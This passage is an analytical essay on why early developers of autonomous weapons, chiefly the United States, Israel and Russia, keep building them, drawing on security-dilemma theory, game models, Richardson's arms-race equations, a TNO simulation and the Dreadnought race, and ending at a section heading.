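# Why early developers of autonomous weapons keep developing them, and how this affects arms negotiations

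## What autonomous weapons are and which states developed them first

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The simplest kind dates back at least to the Second World War, when American engineers built an automatic anti-aircraft system. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2017) found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defences. Later weapons fly to an area and search for a target there. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 but have not agreed on a treaty or a definition. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, lists the United States, Russia and Israel, all early developers, as the leading supporters of leaving the law as it is.

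### Definitions

Official definitions of autonomous weapons agree on the main points and differ in the details. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which American programmes must follow, covers any weapon that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the meaning has not changed.

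The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same words, and adds that selecting a target includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it. The UN expert group's early 2025 draft is broader, covering systems that "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without a user's intervention in those tasks. Read literally, the "and/or" would include a missile that identifies and hits a target chosen by a person, though the drafters left room to exclude certain types later. The Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025) compares these texts and finds that states also mean different things by "human control", "intervention" and "lethality".

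Most borderline cases depend on what it means to select a target. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. So a missile that an officer fires at a known column of tanks is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself for the last stretch. The same missile is autonomous if it is sent to search a valley for any tank of that model.

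A remotely piloted drone such as the American Reaper does not meet the definition, because an operator on the ground controls it and chooses its targets. The difference can be small, though, and Sauer (2016) warned in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* that full autonomy may eventually require only flipping a software switch.

Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition. SIPRI's database of military systems contained 154 with some automated targeting in April 2017. In 50 of them the software advised an operator, who decided whether to fire, while 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement. Some systems are harder to classify, such as Lavender, an AI-assisted system that Israel has used to identify and track suspected Hamas members. Creutz notes that states and companies seem unwilling to take a position on whether cases like this one involve fully autonomous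 weapons. Lavender was an aid only if people had the time and information to reject its suggestions, since a system whose suggestions are always confirmed differs little in practice from an autonomous weapon.

Military AI covers any military use of artificial intelligence, including planning, target identification and autonomous weapons that use it. Not all autonomous weapons use AI, since a weapon can act alone by following fixed rules. Creutz gives the example of Perimeter, a Soviet system for launching a nuclear attack.

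### Autonomy by function

Autonomy is a matter of degree, and a machine can be highly autonomous in one task and not at all in another. SIPRI therefore recommended that the Geneva talks look at autonomy in specific functions and stop trying to classify whole weapons as autonomous or not.

Navigation is the most common autonomous function. The X-47B, an experimental American jet, took off from an aircraft carrier and landed on it by itself, and in 2015 it refuelled in the air. These tasks don't involve attacking anything. Target recognition is a step closer to attack. The MQ-4C Triton, an unarmed American surveillance drone, detects and classifies objects and sends its operators pictures of the types they have requested. The decision to fire matters most for the definition. The Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships against missiles, can make this decision itself. Its computer checks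 whether an object is approaching, whether its path will hit the ship and whether its speed is within a set range. A crew member supervises and can stop it. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that dives into radar stations, performs all three functions by itself after launch.

Specialists describe the human role in terms of a "loop". An operator who must approve each attack is in the loop, and one who watches and can intervene is on the loop. If nobody can intervene, or nobody is watching, people are out of the loop. These terms often describe a weapon's setting rather than the weapon itself. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret, can run in all three modes. A person in the loop can still make a bad decision. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing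 and sending a civilian signal.

Some scholars define autonomous weapons more narrowly. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) call weapons like the Phalanx automatic because they repeat programmed actions within tight limits. They reserve "autonomous" for systems that work unsupervised for long periods, in open and changing surroundings and against varied targets. By that definition, they wrote, autonomous weapons were not yet operational, though SIPRI counted 49 systems able to attack on their own that same year. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that many systems fall in a grey area between the two categories.

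### The first systems

The first autonomous weapons were built for air defence, because aircraft and missiles leave people little time to react. Bell Laboratories and the Radiation Laboratory at MIT invented one such system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. SIPRI found that air defence systems still work the same way: a radar detects an object, and a computer evaluates it by its path and speed. The Soviet Union introduced an air defence missile system in 1957 and then a device that shot down rockets aimed at tanks. Tank protection systems have to act alone because no crew could approve a shot in time. A system that needs 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires from at least 400 metres away.

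Israel pioneered a weapon, the Harpy, that searches for its own target. It developed the Harpy from its experience in the 1982 war in Lebanon, where it used radar-seeking missiles and decoy drones with great success against enemy air defences. The Harpy flies to an area set by its users, searches for radar signals, and attacks the radar it finds. Germany, Britain and the United States began developing similar weapons in the early 1990s but later cancelled them. Cost and technical problems contributed, but SIPRI names the controversy over autonomous targeting as a key reason, and the US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times. Israel went on to dominate the international market for these weapons.

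South Korea developed sentry guns to guard its border with North Korea. The first, Samsung's SGR-A1, detects people by heat and movement and then hands over to an operator, so it is not an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. The army never fielded it in the demilitarised zone because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons there. Another South Korean company, DODAAM, designed the Super aEgis II to detect, warn and shoot by itself. The company added safeguards after prospective buyers worried about mistakes.

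| Date | State | System | What it can do without an operator | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | United States | Mark 56 | Automatic air defence | First of its kind | SIPRI |
| 1957 | Soviet Union | S-75 Dvina | Automatic air defence | Oldest model still in use in 2017 | SIPRI |
| 1978 | Soviet Union | Drozd | Intercepts rockets aimed at a tank | First operational system of its type | SIPRI |
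| By 1988 | United States | Aegis | Defends a ship against missiles | In service | SIPRI |
| Late 1980s to early 1990s | Israel | Harpy | Finds and attacks radars | In service and exported | SIPRI |
| 2006 | South Korea | SGR-A1 | Detects people; an operator fires | Out of service by 2017 | SIPRI |
| 2007 | Israel | Sentry Tech | Detects people; an operator fires | In use on the Gaza border | SIPRI |
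| 2010 | South Korea | Super aEgis II | Detects, warns and fires | In use, with an operator approving fire | SIPRI |
| 2015 | United States | X-47B | Refuels in the air | Demonstrator | Sauer |
| 2016 | United States | Perdix | Flies as a swarm of 103 small drones | Demonstration | Altmann and Sauer |
| By 2017 | United Kingdom | Dual-Mode Brimstone | Searches an area for armoured vehicles and attacks them | In service | SIPRI |
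| 2020 | Turkey | Kargu-2 | Disputed | Alleged attack in Libya | Creutz |
| 2024 | China | Robot dog with a machine gun | Not public | Public presentation | Creutz |
| 2025 | China | Jiutian, a drone that carries a swarm | Not public | First flight in December | Creutz |

Much of what outsiders know about these weapons comes from the companies that sell them. SIPRI looked for three independent sources on each system and often had trouble finding them. DODAAM advertises that its turret can spot a person three kilometres away in daylight. Kongsberg, a Norwegian manufacturer, says its anti-ship missile has a close to zero chance of attacking a civilian vessel by mistake. Neither figure is based on use in war. Reports of actual use suggest that militaries are more cautious than this advertising implies. Azerbaijan's forces struck six Armenian targets in April 2016 with the Harop, a later version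 of the Harpy, and reportedly kept an operator in the loop. DODAAM says all its customers require an operator to approve fire.

Governments are not much clearer than companies. Britain's Ministry of Defence described the Taranis, a prototype combat drone, as "fully autonomous" and as needing almost no operator, but also said that people would always control the operation of weapons. The most serious allegation concerns Turkey's Kargu-2 drones. UN reports raise the possibility that they hunted down and killed fighters in Libya in 2020, but Creutz concludes that it remains unclear whether any fully autonomous weapon has yet killed a person in battle. The evidence on the Chinese systems consists of a public showing and a maiden flight, and outsiders cannot tell from either whether the software chooses targets.

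### Who counts as an early developer

An early developer is a state that funded or fielded autonomous weapons before its rivals did, whether or not it is ahead today. The label applies to one type of weapon at a time, because a state can be early with one type and late with another. The United States pioneered systems that protect tanks against rockets, but by 2017 it had never formally fielded one, while Israel and Russia had produced the widest variety. It also abandoned its first search-and-attack drones, then pioneered small loitering munitions in the late 2000s. These drones circle over an area before diving at a target, and most are remotely controlled.

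Experience with defensive systems is also a poor predictor of strength in machine learning, in which software learns from examples. Target recognition in older weapons dates from the 1970s and only checks whether a signal matches a stored template. In 2017 SIPRI found machine learning only in experimental weapons research. A navy that has run automatic guns for decades knows a lot about radar, fire control and supervising machines, but that experience has not given it a model that can tell a school bus from a tank. Universities and commercial firms now do much of the relevant work. For example, Altmann and Sauer note that the price of laser sensors for self-driving cars fell from five figures to a few hundred dollars. States that start late can buy such parts as easily as early developers can.

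The United States, Israel and Russia (through its Soviet inheritance) are early developers of autonomous weapons by almost any definition. South Korea is one only for sentry guns. Britain funded early work but dropped part of it, and Turkey came later. China pioneered none of the older types. Some experts cited by Creutz assert that it develops autonomous weapons four or five times as fast as the United States, though a faster pace would not show that China is ahead.

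### Rivalry and the talks in Geneva

Explanations of why states keep building autonomous weapons usually start from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make another less safe, so the other responds. In an arms race, rival states build up their weapons rapidly in response to each other. Altmann and Sauer expect the pressure to build to be greatest when a new technology seems close and promises a clear advantage, because each side then watches the other and guesses at what it cannot see. Sauer reports that Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, gave a mild version of this reasoning in March 2016. Work said that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, but added that it might face a rival "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are".

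The main forum for discussing limits on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 UN treaty on weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. It works through protocols on particular weapons, one of which banned blinding lasers in advance. The members took up autonomous weapons in 2014, and in 2016 they set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all of them. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its report on that work on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Under the consensus rule, any one of the 128 member states can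 block a decision. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers stopped the members from opening treaty negotiations that November. The members gave the expert group until 2028 to draft a text and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

Two claims connect the history of these weapons with the deadlock in Geneva. The first is that states that start early are under pressure to continue, because rivals can copy their weapons, surpass them or find ways to counter them. Germany, Britain and the United States have all cancelled programmes, which suggests that any such pressure is not always strong enough to prevent cancellation. The second claim is that the competition changes which limits each state will accept, and so moves negotiating positions further apart. Israel,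 Russia and the United States all started early and all oppose new binding rules, which fits this claim but would also fit the simpler explanation that powerful militaries dislike limits on any weapon they might want.

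## How one state's weapons programme becomes another's reason to build

The security dilemma can draw two states into an arms race even if neither wants to attack the other. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traced this problem to the lack of any authority above states that could enforce their promises. A state that arms itself often alarms its neighbours, because many of the weapons that protect it could also be used against them. Before 1914 Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut off German trade and seize German colonies, whatever the British intended.

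Governments make the dilemma worse when they don't notice it. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, suggested to senators that only a guilty state would think the NATO treaty was aimed at it. A government that reasons like this will take a rival's build-up as proof of bad intentions, when the rival may simply be afraid. Even good intentions offer limited reassurance, because today's leaders cannot bind their successors.

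Autonomous weapons can easily raise fears about a rival's capabilities, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a new drone chooses its own targets. A state that plans cautiously will assume that it does, which gives that state a reason to speed up its own programme.

### Attack and defence

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma varies over time, depending on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones.

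Whether attack or defence has the advantage depends partly on cost. If a state can offset each dollar of its rival's attacking forces with less than a dollar of defences, each response costs less than the move that provoked it, and the build-up dies down. The advantage also depends on timing. When the side that strikes first is likely to win, a frightened state may attack rather than wait, even if it would have preferred peace.

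The evidence is mixed on whether autonomous weapons favour attack or defence. Automatic guns that shoot down missiles help the defender. Swarms probably help the attacker, because many small drones can arrive from several directions at once and overwhelm a defence. Altmann and Sauer expect swarms to create a strong incentive to attack first, since they are also cheap and put no pilots at risk. Each small drone could carry a few hundred grams at most, but that is enough to kill a political leader or damage an antenna. Altmann and Sauer also list lasers, microwaves, nets and trained hunting birds as possible defences, and in 2017 they thought it unclear which side would have the advantage. Jervis found the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 similarly hard to judge. Early analyses concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the advantage of defence, but later ones cast doubt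 on this.

Uncertainty about whether offence or defence has the advantage is dangerous because governments act on what they believe. In Jervis's view, defence had the advantage in Europe before the First World War. Leaders believed that offence did, and once war seemed likely they raced to mobilise first.

Jervis distinguished defensive weapons from offensive ones mainly by mobility and surprise. A fort cannot be used to invade, while a weapon that depends on surprise is nearly always meant for attack. By this test, a South Korean sentry gun bolted to the ground is plainly defensive, but a long-range drone that hunts for tanks is not. Many weapons fall in between. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt needed them to cover its troops when it attacked Israel in 1973. Autonomy makes the distinction harder to draw, as Altmann and Sauer point out, because some automatic defences can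 also fire back at the source of an incoming shot.

Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons for attack and defence look the same** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and may strike first | A dilemma exists, but all sides may still be able to feel secure |
| **Weapons for attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; others get some warning | Doubly stable |

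Fixed air defences and sentry guns belong near the bottom right. Mobile drones that search for targets belong in the top row, because the same drone can stop an invading force or clear the way for one. Their column depends on whether swarms or defences prove stronger, which is still unsettled. So the dilemma should be weak for the oldest autonomous weapons and stronger for those states are developing now.

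Between nuclear states, defensive weapons can look offensive. Each state deters the other by being able to retaliate after an attack, so anything that protects a state from retaliation looks like preparation for striking first. Jervis gave the example of forces that hunt submarines, since they threaten the missiles the other side relies on. Altmann and Sauer apply similar reasoning to autonomous weapons, which could track missile submarines or attack command systems. They note that Russia was reportedly alarmed when Americans suggested using stealthy drones for missile defence. They expect the mere possibility of a first strike with autonomous weapons to make nuclear rivals more nervous, even though an attacker might have little confidence that it would work.

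### Speed and crises

Autonomous weapons could also make it easier for a crisis to turn into a war. Altmann and Sauer start from the military value of speed. A remotely controlled drone has to send information to its operator and wait for a command, and the operator needs time to think. An autonomous drone avoids both delays and will tend to beat a remotely controlled one. Each side therefore has a reason to remove the operator, particularly if it expects the other side to do so.

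Suppose two such forces face each other at close range during a political crisis. Their software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, and a swarm that waits may be destroyed. Sunlight glinting off metal might look like a rocket flame, or a drone might malfunction and swerve. If one side's software responds and the other's responds in turn, fighting will have begun before anyone has checked the original signal. Neither military could have tested this exchange beforehand, because neither has access to the other's software.

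Altmann and Sauer support the argument with cases from commerce. In April 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse of American share prices. The exchange's safety mechanisms suspended trading, but nothing comparable could suspend a battle. During the Cold War, false warnings of nuclear attack did not lead to war, partly because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and people used the time to check.

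These cases show that programs can react to each other in ways nobody planned, but they don't show how often armed systems would do so. Altmann and Sauer also acknowledge that very fast weapons could destroy friendly forces before anyone could intervene, which gives commanders an incentive to keep a person involved. Their scenario also requires autonomous weapons on both sides. If only one state has them, it may be more willing to use force, but no second program can set off a chain reaction.

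Fear of such a crisis can in turn fuel the arms race. A state that thinks a sudden attack could destroy its forces will look for ways to help them survive, as nuclear states did when they put missiles on submarines. Its rival then has a new capability to worry about.

### Two games

If both sides can see where this leads, they might agree to stop. Whether such an agreement can hold depends on what each side wants most, as two simple games show. In each game, two states choose either to build a weapon or to hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers rank the outcomes from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), with State A's ranking first.

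The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from two suspects who would each gain by informing on the other:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can spoil the hunt by running after a rabbit:

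| Stag hunt | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **A builds** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

The two games differ only in whether a state would rather be the only one with the weapon or have neither side possess it. In the prisoner's dilemma, it prefers to be the only one. Building is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so both build, and both end up worse off than if they had held back. An agreement fails even if each is certain that the other will keep it, because that certainty makes cheating more attractive.

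In the stag hunt, each state does best by matching the other. Neither has a reason to break mutual restraint while both expect it to hold, so it can last, but if either expects the other to build, both will build.

The more a state stands to lose by being left behind, the more confident it must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 4 to it, building alone 3, mutual building 2 and being left behind 1. Holding back is the better choice if the state thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back too. If being left behind is worth −5, perhaps because it could mean losing a war, that threshold rises to 87.5%, even though the order of preferences is the same and the game is still a stag hunt. Jervis considered this fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. Americans debating the hydrogen bomb also disagreed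 about how dangerous it would be to fall behind. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, while supporters predicted catastrophe.

States in a prisoner's dilemma are more likely to cooperate if they expect to face the same choice indefinitely. Each can then respond to a breach by building the weapons too, and the long-term loss from this may outweigh the short-term gain from cheating. This only works if states can detect each other's breaches.

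Writers on AI often describe autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma, but the description of an AI risk usually isn't enough to settle which game the actors are playing. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI models behave in such games, includes a scenario in which a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous strike drones or speed up their deployment. The minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival keeps to the limit. The researchers assumed that ranking, because they had asked an AI model to write the scenario as a prisoner's dilemma. When the same model sorted 604 AI risks that involve several actors, it matched each risk to about three different games on average.

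Evidence that a state is in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma would have to show what it does, or would do, when it is confident that its rival is holding back. A state in a stag hunt should slow down when its rival verifiably cancels a programme, and should welcome inspections of both sides, since it builds mainly because it doubts its rival's restraint. The prisoner's dilemma fits better if a state keeps building against rivals that clearly lack the weapon, or wants inspections only of others. This evidence can mislead, because a state may keep building out of fear of a third country, or refuse inspectors to protect unrelated secrets.

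Public statements are less useful. Robert Work's 2016 warning that a rival might be more willing to hand decisions to machines sounds like a stag hunt, in which the United States would hold back if others did. But a government that wanted the weapon for itself would have good reason to say the same thing. Internal documents are better evidence, but they can leave out the outcome that matters, in which neither side builds. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo that recommended building a railway near the Afghan border after comparing only the results if Britain built, if Russia built and if both did.

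### Why software is hard to verify

Inspection helps most when each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. Jervis thought that even a perfect inspection system could not guarantee a rival's future intentions, but it could calm immediate fears and warn of new dangers. Inspectors need something to look at. They can count missiles in their silos or measure a warship, and a state needs time to replace weapons it has given up.

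Autonomy leaves inspectors with much less evidence. A drone that needs an operator's approval and one that doesn't can look identical from the outside, as Altmann and Sauer note. Inspectors would have to examine the software, which no state is likely to allow because it would expose how its weapons work. A state that did allow it could still pass the inspection and change the program back within minutes.

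Altmann and Sauer propose checking how states have used their weapons. Each weapon would carry a "glass box" that securely records its sensor data and the commands it exchanges with its operators. If another state suspected an illegal autonomous attack, it could demand the records, and the accused state would give encrypted copies to an international organisation. Investigators could then check whether a person had controlled both the choice of target and the attack.

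If states cannot tamper with such records, they could help enforce a rule on the use of autonomous weapons. They would do less to prevent an arms race. A government could keep its operators in control throughout peacetime, have perfect records to prove it, and still switch to autonomous attack on the first day of a war. Its rivals know this and will want to be able to do the same. If the arms race is a stag hunt, they lack the confidence to hold back, and if it is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they may discover the breach too late to respond.

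Effective defences against autonomous weapons, like better inspection, would make an agreement easier to keep, because a state that could survive being cheated needs less proof of its rival's honesty. Jervis also recommended dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. This would be harder with autonomous weapons, because a software update could change a whole fleet at once.

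### Richardson's equations

The two games show whether states will build but not how much, or how a build-up develops over time. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who turned to the study of war, described this process with two equations. In the simplest version both states have the same characteristics:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

Here x and y are the two states' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The number k measures how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, and a measures how much the burden of its own arms holds it back. The number g measures the grievances or ambitions that lead a state to arm even when its rival has no arms.

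With a = 0.5, g = 1 and time measured in years, the outcome depends on k. If k = 0.3, each state's restraint outweighs its reaction to the other, and both rates of change fall to zero when x and y equal g/(a − k) = 1/0.2 = 5. If k = 0.6, the reaction outweighs the restraint. Adding the two equations gives d(x + y)/dt = 0.1(x + y) + 2, which is always positive, so the total grows at an increasing rate. A small difference in how strongly states react to each other can therefore determine whether the build-up levels off or keeps accelerating.

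To see what happens to an early developer's lead, subtract the second equation from the first:

d(x − y)/dt = −(a + k)(x − y)

The lead shrinks at a rate of a + k, which is 0.8 a year in the stable case and 1.1 in the runaway case. The leader builds more slowly than the follower because it faces a smaller rival arsenal and bears a heavier burden from its own. The table shows the case where one state starts with 4 units of arms and the other with none.

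| Year | Leader, k = 0.3 | Follower, k = 0.3 | Gap | Leader, k = 0.6 | Follower, k = 0.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 3.44 | 1.65 | 1.80 | 3.93 | 2.60 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 3.93 | 3.86 | 0.07 | 9.79 | 9.78 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 4.59 | 4.59 | 0.00 | 22.62 | 22.62 | 0.00 |

Stronger reactions make the race worse but close the gap between the two states sooner. In the runaway case, the early start leaves both states more heavily armed. Each has 22.62 units after ten years, compared with 17.18 if both had started from zero. But the state that started first gains no lasting advantage over the other. States with different values of k, a or g can settle at different levels, but those levels don't depend on which state started first.

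Richardson tested his equations on the military budgets of the two European alliances before the First World War. If the model is right, the yearly increase in their combined spending should rise in a straight line with the spending itself, and it roughly did. But budgets that grow by a steady percentage for purely domestic reasons also produce a straight line, so evidence that real programmes respond to each other has to come from the programmes themselves.

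The equations explain how two states can drive each other to build, but they don't distinguish the early developer from the latecomer, so they can't explain why early developers would have special reasons to continue. Models of technology races offer one possible explanation, because in them the lead itself is valuable and a state can lose it.

### A simulation of autonomous arms races

Wilmes and van Waas, researchers at the Dutch research institute TNO, extended this kind of model to autonomous weapons in *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (2024). They added budgets, personnel and technology to an earlier computer version of Richardson's equations, drawing on published research and interviews with Dutch defence specialists. The article is based on Wilmes's master's thesis, *Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (2023), which gives the assumptions in more detail.

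In the simulation, a stronger state begins with 1,000 to 5,000 autonomous systems and a rising state with 100 to 1,500. Each estimates the number and quality of its rival's systems, with some error, and decides how large a margin of superiority it wants. It then orders new systems, which arrive after a delay, and raises its defence budget if the money runs out. Meanwhile, research makes the systems more sophisticated and more autonomous. Wilmes and van Waas ran the model 5,000 times over 30 simulated years, each time with a different combination of starting conditions.

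They counted a run as an arms race if either state's defence spending rose by more than half within five years. They write in their abstract that most runs lead to races, but the share in their results is about 40%. Both states were racing in 79% of those cases. Races were more common when both states reacted quickly to each other, which matches the role of k in Richardson's equations. Races were also more common when the rising state began with weak forces but improved its technology quickly. Competition was most intense when the rising state nearly matched the quality of its rival's systems, because the stronger state then expanded its own forces rapidly.

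A state "wins" if it has the more effective autonomous force after 30 years, measured as the number of systems multiplied by their average effectiveness. The stronger state won about a quarter of the races. Wilmes and van Waas conclude that the stronger state should avoid racing because it keeps its lead when there is no race, but it won only half of the runs without one.

Wilmes also tested policies that might prevent a race. Under one, states agreed to cap autonomy at the level where a machine carries out its own suggestions only after a person approves them. Under the others, the stronger state cut off its rival's funding, or its access to scientists and components, once the rival caught up.

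| Policy | Runs with an arms race | Races won by the stronger state | Other runs won by the stronger state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 24% | 50% |
| Cap from the start | 24% | 10% | 50% |
| Cap from year 15 | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| Cap once either state passes the limit | 32% | 10% | 48% |
| Cutting off funding | 14% | 54% | 68% |
| Cutting off scientists and components | 35% | 18% | 54% |
| Cutting off all three | 10% | 87% | 85% |

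Wilmes and van Waas warn that a cap could be counterproductive, because states that cannot compete on quality will compete on numbers. In their results, however, every version of the cap leads to fewer races, although it lowers the stronger state's chance of winning those that remain.

When both states could sabotage each other in all these ways, the races disappeared and the stronger state came out ahead in 97% of runs. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the model assumes that sabotage always succeeds, costs nothing and provokes no other retaliation. Real export controls let some goods through, and Wilmes and van Waas give the example of Dutch chips that turned up in Iranian drones used by Russia.

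Other results also depend heavily on the assumptions. To represent the rising state's lower ethical standards, Wilmes and van Waas assume that it needs 0.01 to 2 operators per system, against 0.5 to 10 for the stronger state. They also assume that its economy grows by 5 to 10% a year, against 1 to 7% for the stronger state. These assumptions partly produce their finding that a state that insists on human control risks losing. The 40% figure also depends on the ranges they chose, so it is not a forecast. In two-thirds of the races, at least one state spent more than 46% of its economic output on defence, a level that Wilmes herself treats as extreme. Without those cases, races would make up only about 13% of the original runs.

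The model also leaves out diplomacy, trade, allies and war. It does not distinguish between offensive and defensive weapons, so it cannot be used to test Jervis's argument about that distinction. In the model, a large head start often fails to last against a rival that grows faster and needs fewer operators. The model does not show whether starting early gives a state any extra reason to keep going, because both states follow the same rule for deciding how much to build.

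## Why a state with a lead keeps developing

In Richardson's equations, the state with more weapons can build more slowly than its rival. Slowing down is riskier for a state whose lead is in technology, because rivals can learn from its weapon.

Rivals first learn that the idea works. Suppose five designs for a drone that finds its own targets look equally promising, each costs $100 million to test, and only one works. A state that tests them in random order will spend $300 million on average to find it. A rival that has seen the successful design in service can test that one alone for $100 million, or less if it can buy the same parts, hire the engineers or steal the plans.

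A rival can also look for a way to defeat the weapon instead of building its own. A radar crew can hide from the Harpy for a while by switching off its transmitter, and the drone can partly counter this by circling and waiting. Countermeasures like this force the leader to keep improving its weapon even if nobody else builds one.

A state with a lead may also keep developing because it fears being overtaken. Even if it is comfortably ahead, it cannot know what a rival would do with an advantage of its own, and continued development may keep the rival from ever catching up.

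Some leads last. Israel kept its lead in search-and-attack drones, but the countries that cancelled similar weapons were not its enemies, so they had less reason to match it than a rival would.

### HMS Dreadnought

Britain's navy is the best-known case of a leader undermining its own lead. HMS Dreadnought, launched in February 1906, carried ten 12-inch guns, while earlier battleships usually had four heavy guns and a mixture of lighter ones. Steam turbines also made it about three knots faster. Navies soon measured their strength in "dreadnoughts", and Britain's older battleships, the world's largest such fleet, lost much of their value.

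Germany laid down no battleships for about a year and a half while its designers prepared a response, then began its first dreadnoughts in the summer of 1907. A 1908 law raised its building rate to four large warships a year. In 1909 the British government feared that Germany was secretly building even faster, and eventually ordered eight in a single programme. Britain also made its first dreadnoughts outdated by moving to 13.5-inch and then 15-inch guns. Cheap countermeasures also appeared. In October 1914 a German mine sank HMS Audacious, a dreadnought in service for about a year.

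People argued from the start over whether Britain had gained or lost by building the first dreadnought. Admiral Frederick Richards, a former head of the navy, complained that Britain had in effect scrapped its whole fleet at the height of its strength. Germany could never have caught up in older battleships, but in dreadnoughts it began only one ship behind. Britain also had the good alternative of letting others innovate and then outbuilding them. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad warship in 1859, and Britain launched a more powerful one the next year.

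Defenders of the decision replied that the old fleet was about to lose its value anyway. The US Congress had authorised two battleships armed only with big guns in March 1905, before work on Dreadnought began, and Japan was planning something similar. Because Britain moved first, its ship was in service almost three years before the first German equivalent. At the start of August 1914, Britain had 20 dreadnought battleships to Germany's 13.

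The disagreement depends on how soon Germany would have built such ships if Britain had waited. German designers were already studying battleships with more heavy guns, so the delay might have been short, in which case Britain gave up little by building first and gained a head start. But American and Japanese ships did not threaten Britain in the way German ones did, and a few more years of unchallenged superiority in the North Sea would have been valuable. The final count of 20 to 13 doesn't settle the question, because Britain spent heavily to reach it and might have kept a wider margin for less money by waiting.

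Military powers with large fleets of crewed aircraft and warships now face a similar choice. If cheap autonomous weapons can destroy expensive ships and planes, the states with the largest fleets have the most to lose. That gives them a reason not to develop these weapons, as long as they think others will hold back too. Once they expect a rival to go ahead, the risk to their fleets becomes a reason to develop the weapons first.

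### How easily rivals can copy

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli used this naval race in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) to argue that copying weapons has become much harder since then. German shipyards and gunmakers already had most of the skills needed to build a dreadnought, so they could close the gap in a few years. Modern weapons are far more complex. Gilli and Gilli contrasted the German effort with China's attempts to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter that depends on many small solutions to problems of materials, engines and software. Much of that knowledge exists only in the experience of the engineers and firms that worked on the aircraft, so a spy can't get it by stealing blueprints.

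If rivals need decades to build a weapon as good as the leader's, even after seeing that it works, the leader has less to fear from them and could slow development for years without losing its lead.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, replied later that year that stealth fighters may be a poor guide to AI. Governments and their contractors developed stealth mainly for military use, whereas commercial firms in many countries lead the development of AI. He had set out this view in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He expected military applications built on commercial AI to spread quickly, giving the first state to use them only a brief advantage, but thought the lead could last longer if an application needed specifically military technology. He also thought armed forces would differ in how well they reorganised to use AI, so a state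 could get much less than its rival from the same software.

The two positions conflict less over autonomous weapons than they seem to, because some parts of these weapons are easy to copy and others are not. A small drone with a commercial camera and a program that recognises vehicles is close to Horowitz's case. An autonomous combat jet is closer to the F-22, since its software is of little use without the engine and airframe. The jet's developer therefore has more time before rivals appear, while the drone's developer should expect them soon, particularly in wartime, when armies can examine each other's wreckage.

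The argument from copying is therefore strongest for cheap weapons. The leader also has the least to protect with these weapons, because a state that loses a two-year lead in small drones can buy or build the next model as quickly as anyone else. Whether the leader should keep spending depends on how its rival will respond to being behind. Economists have studied this question in races between firms.

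### When a follower gives up

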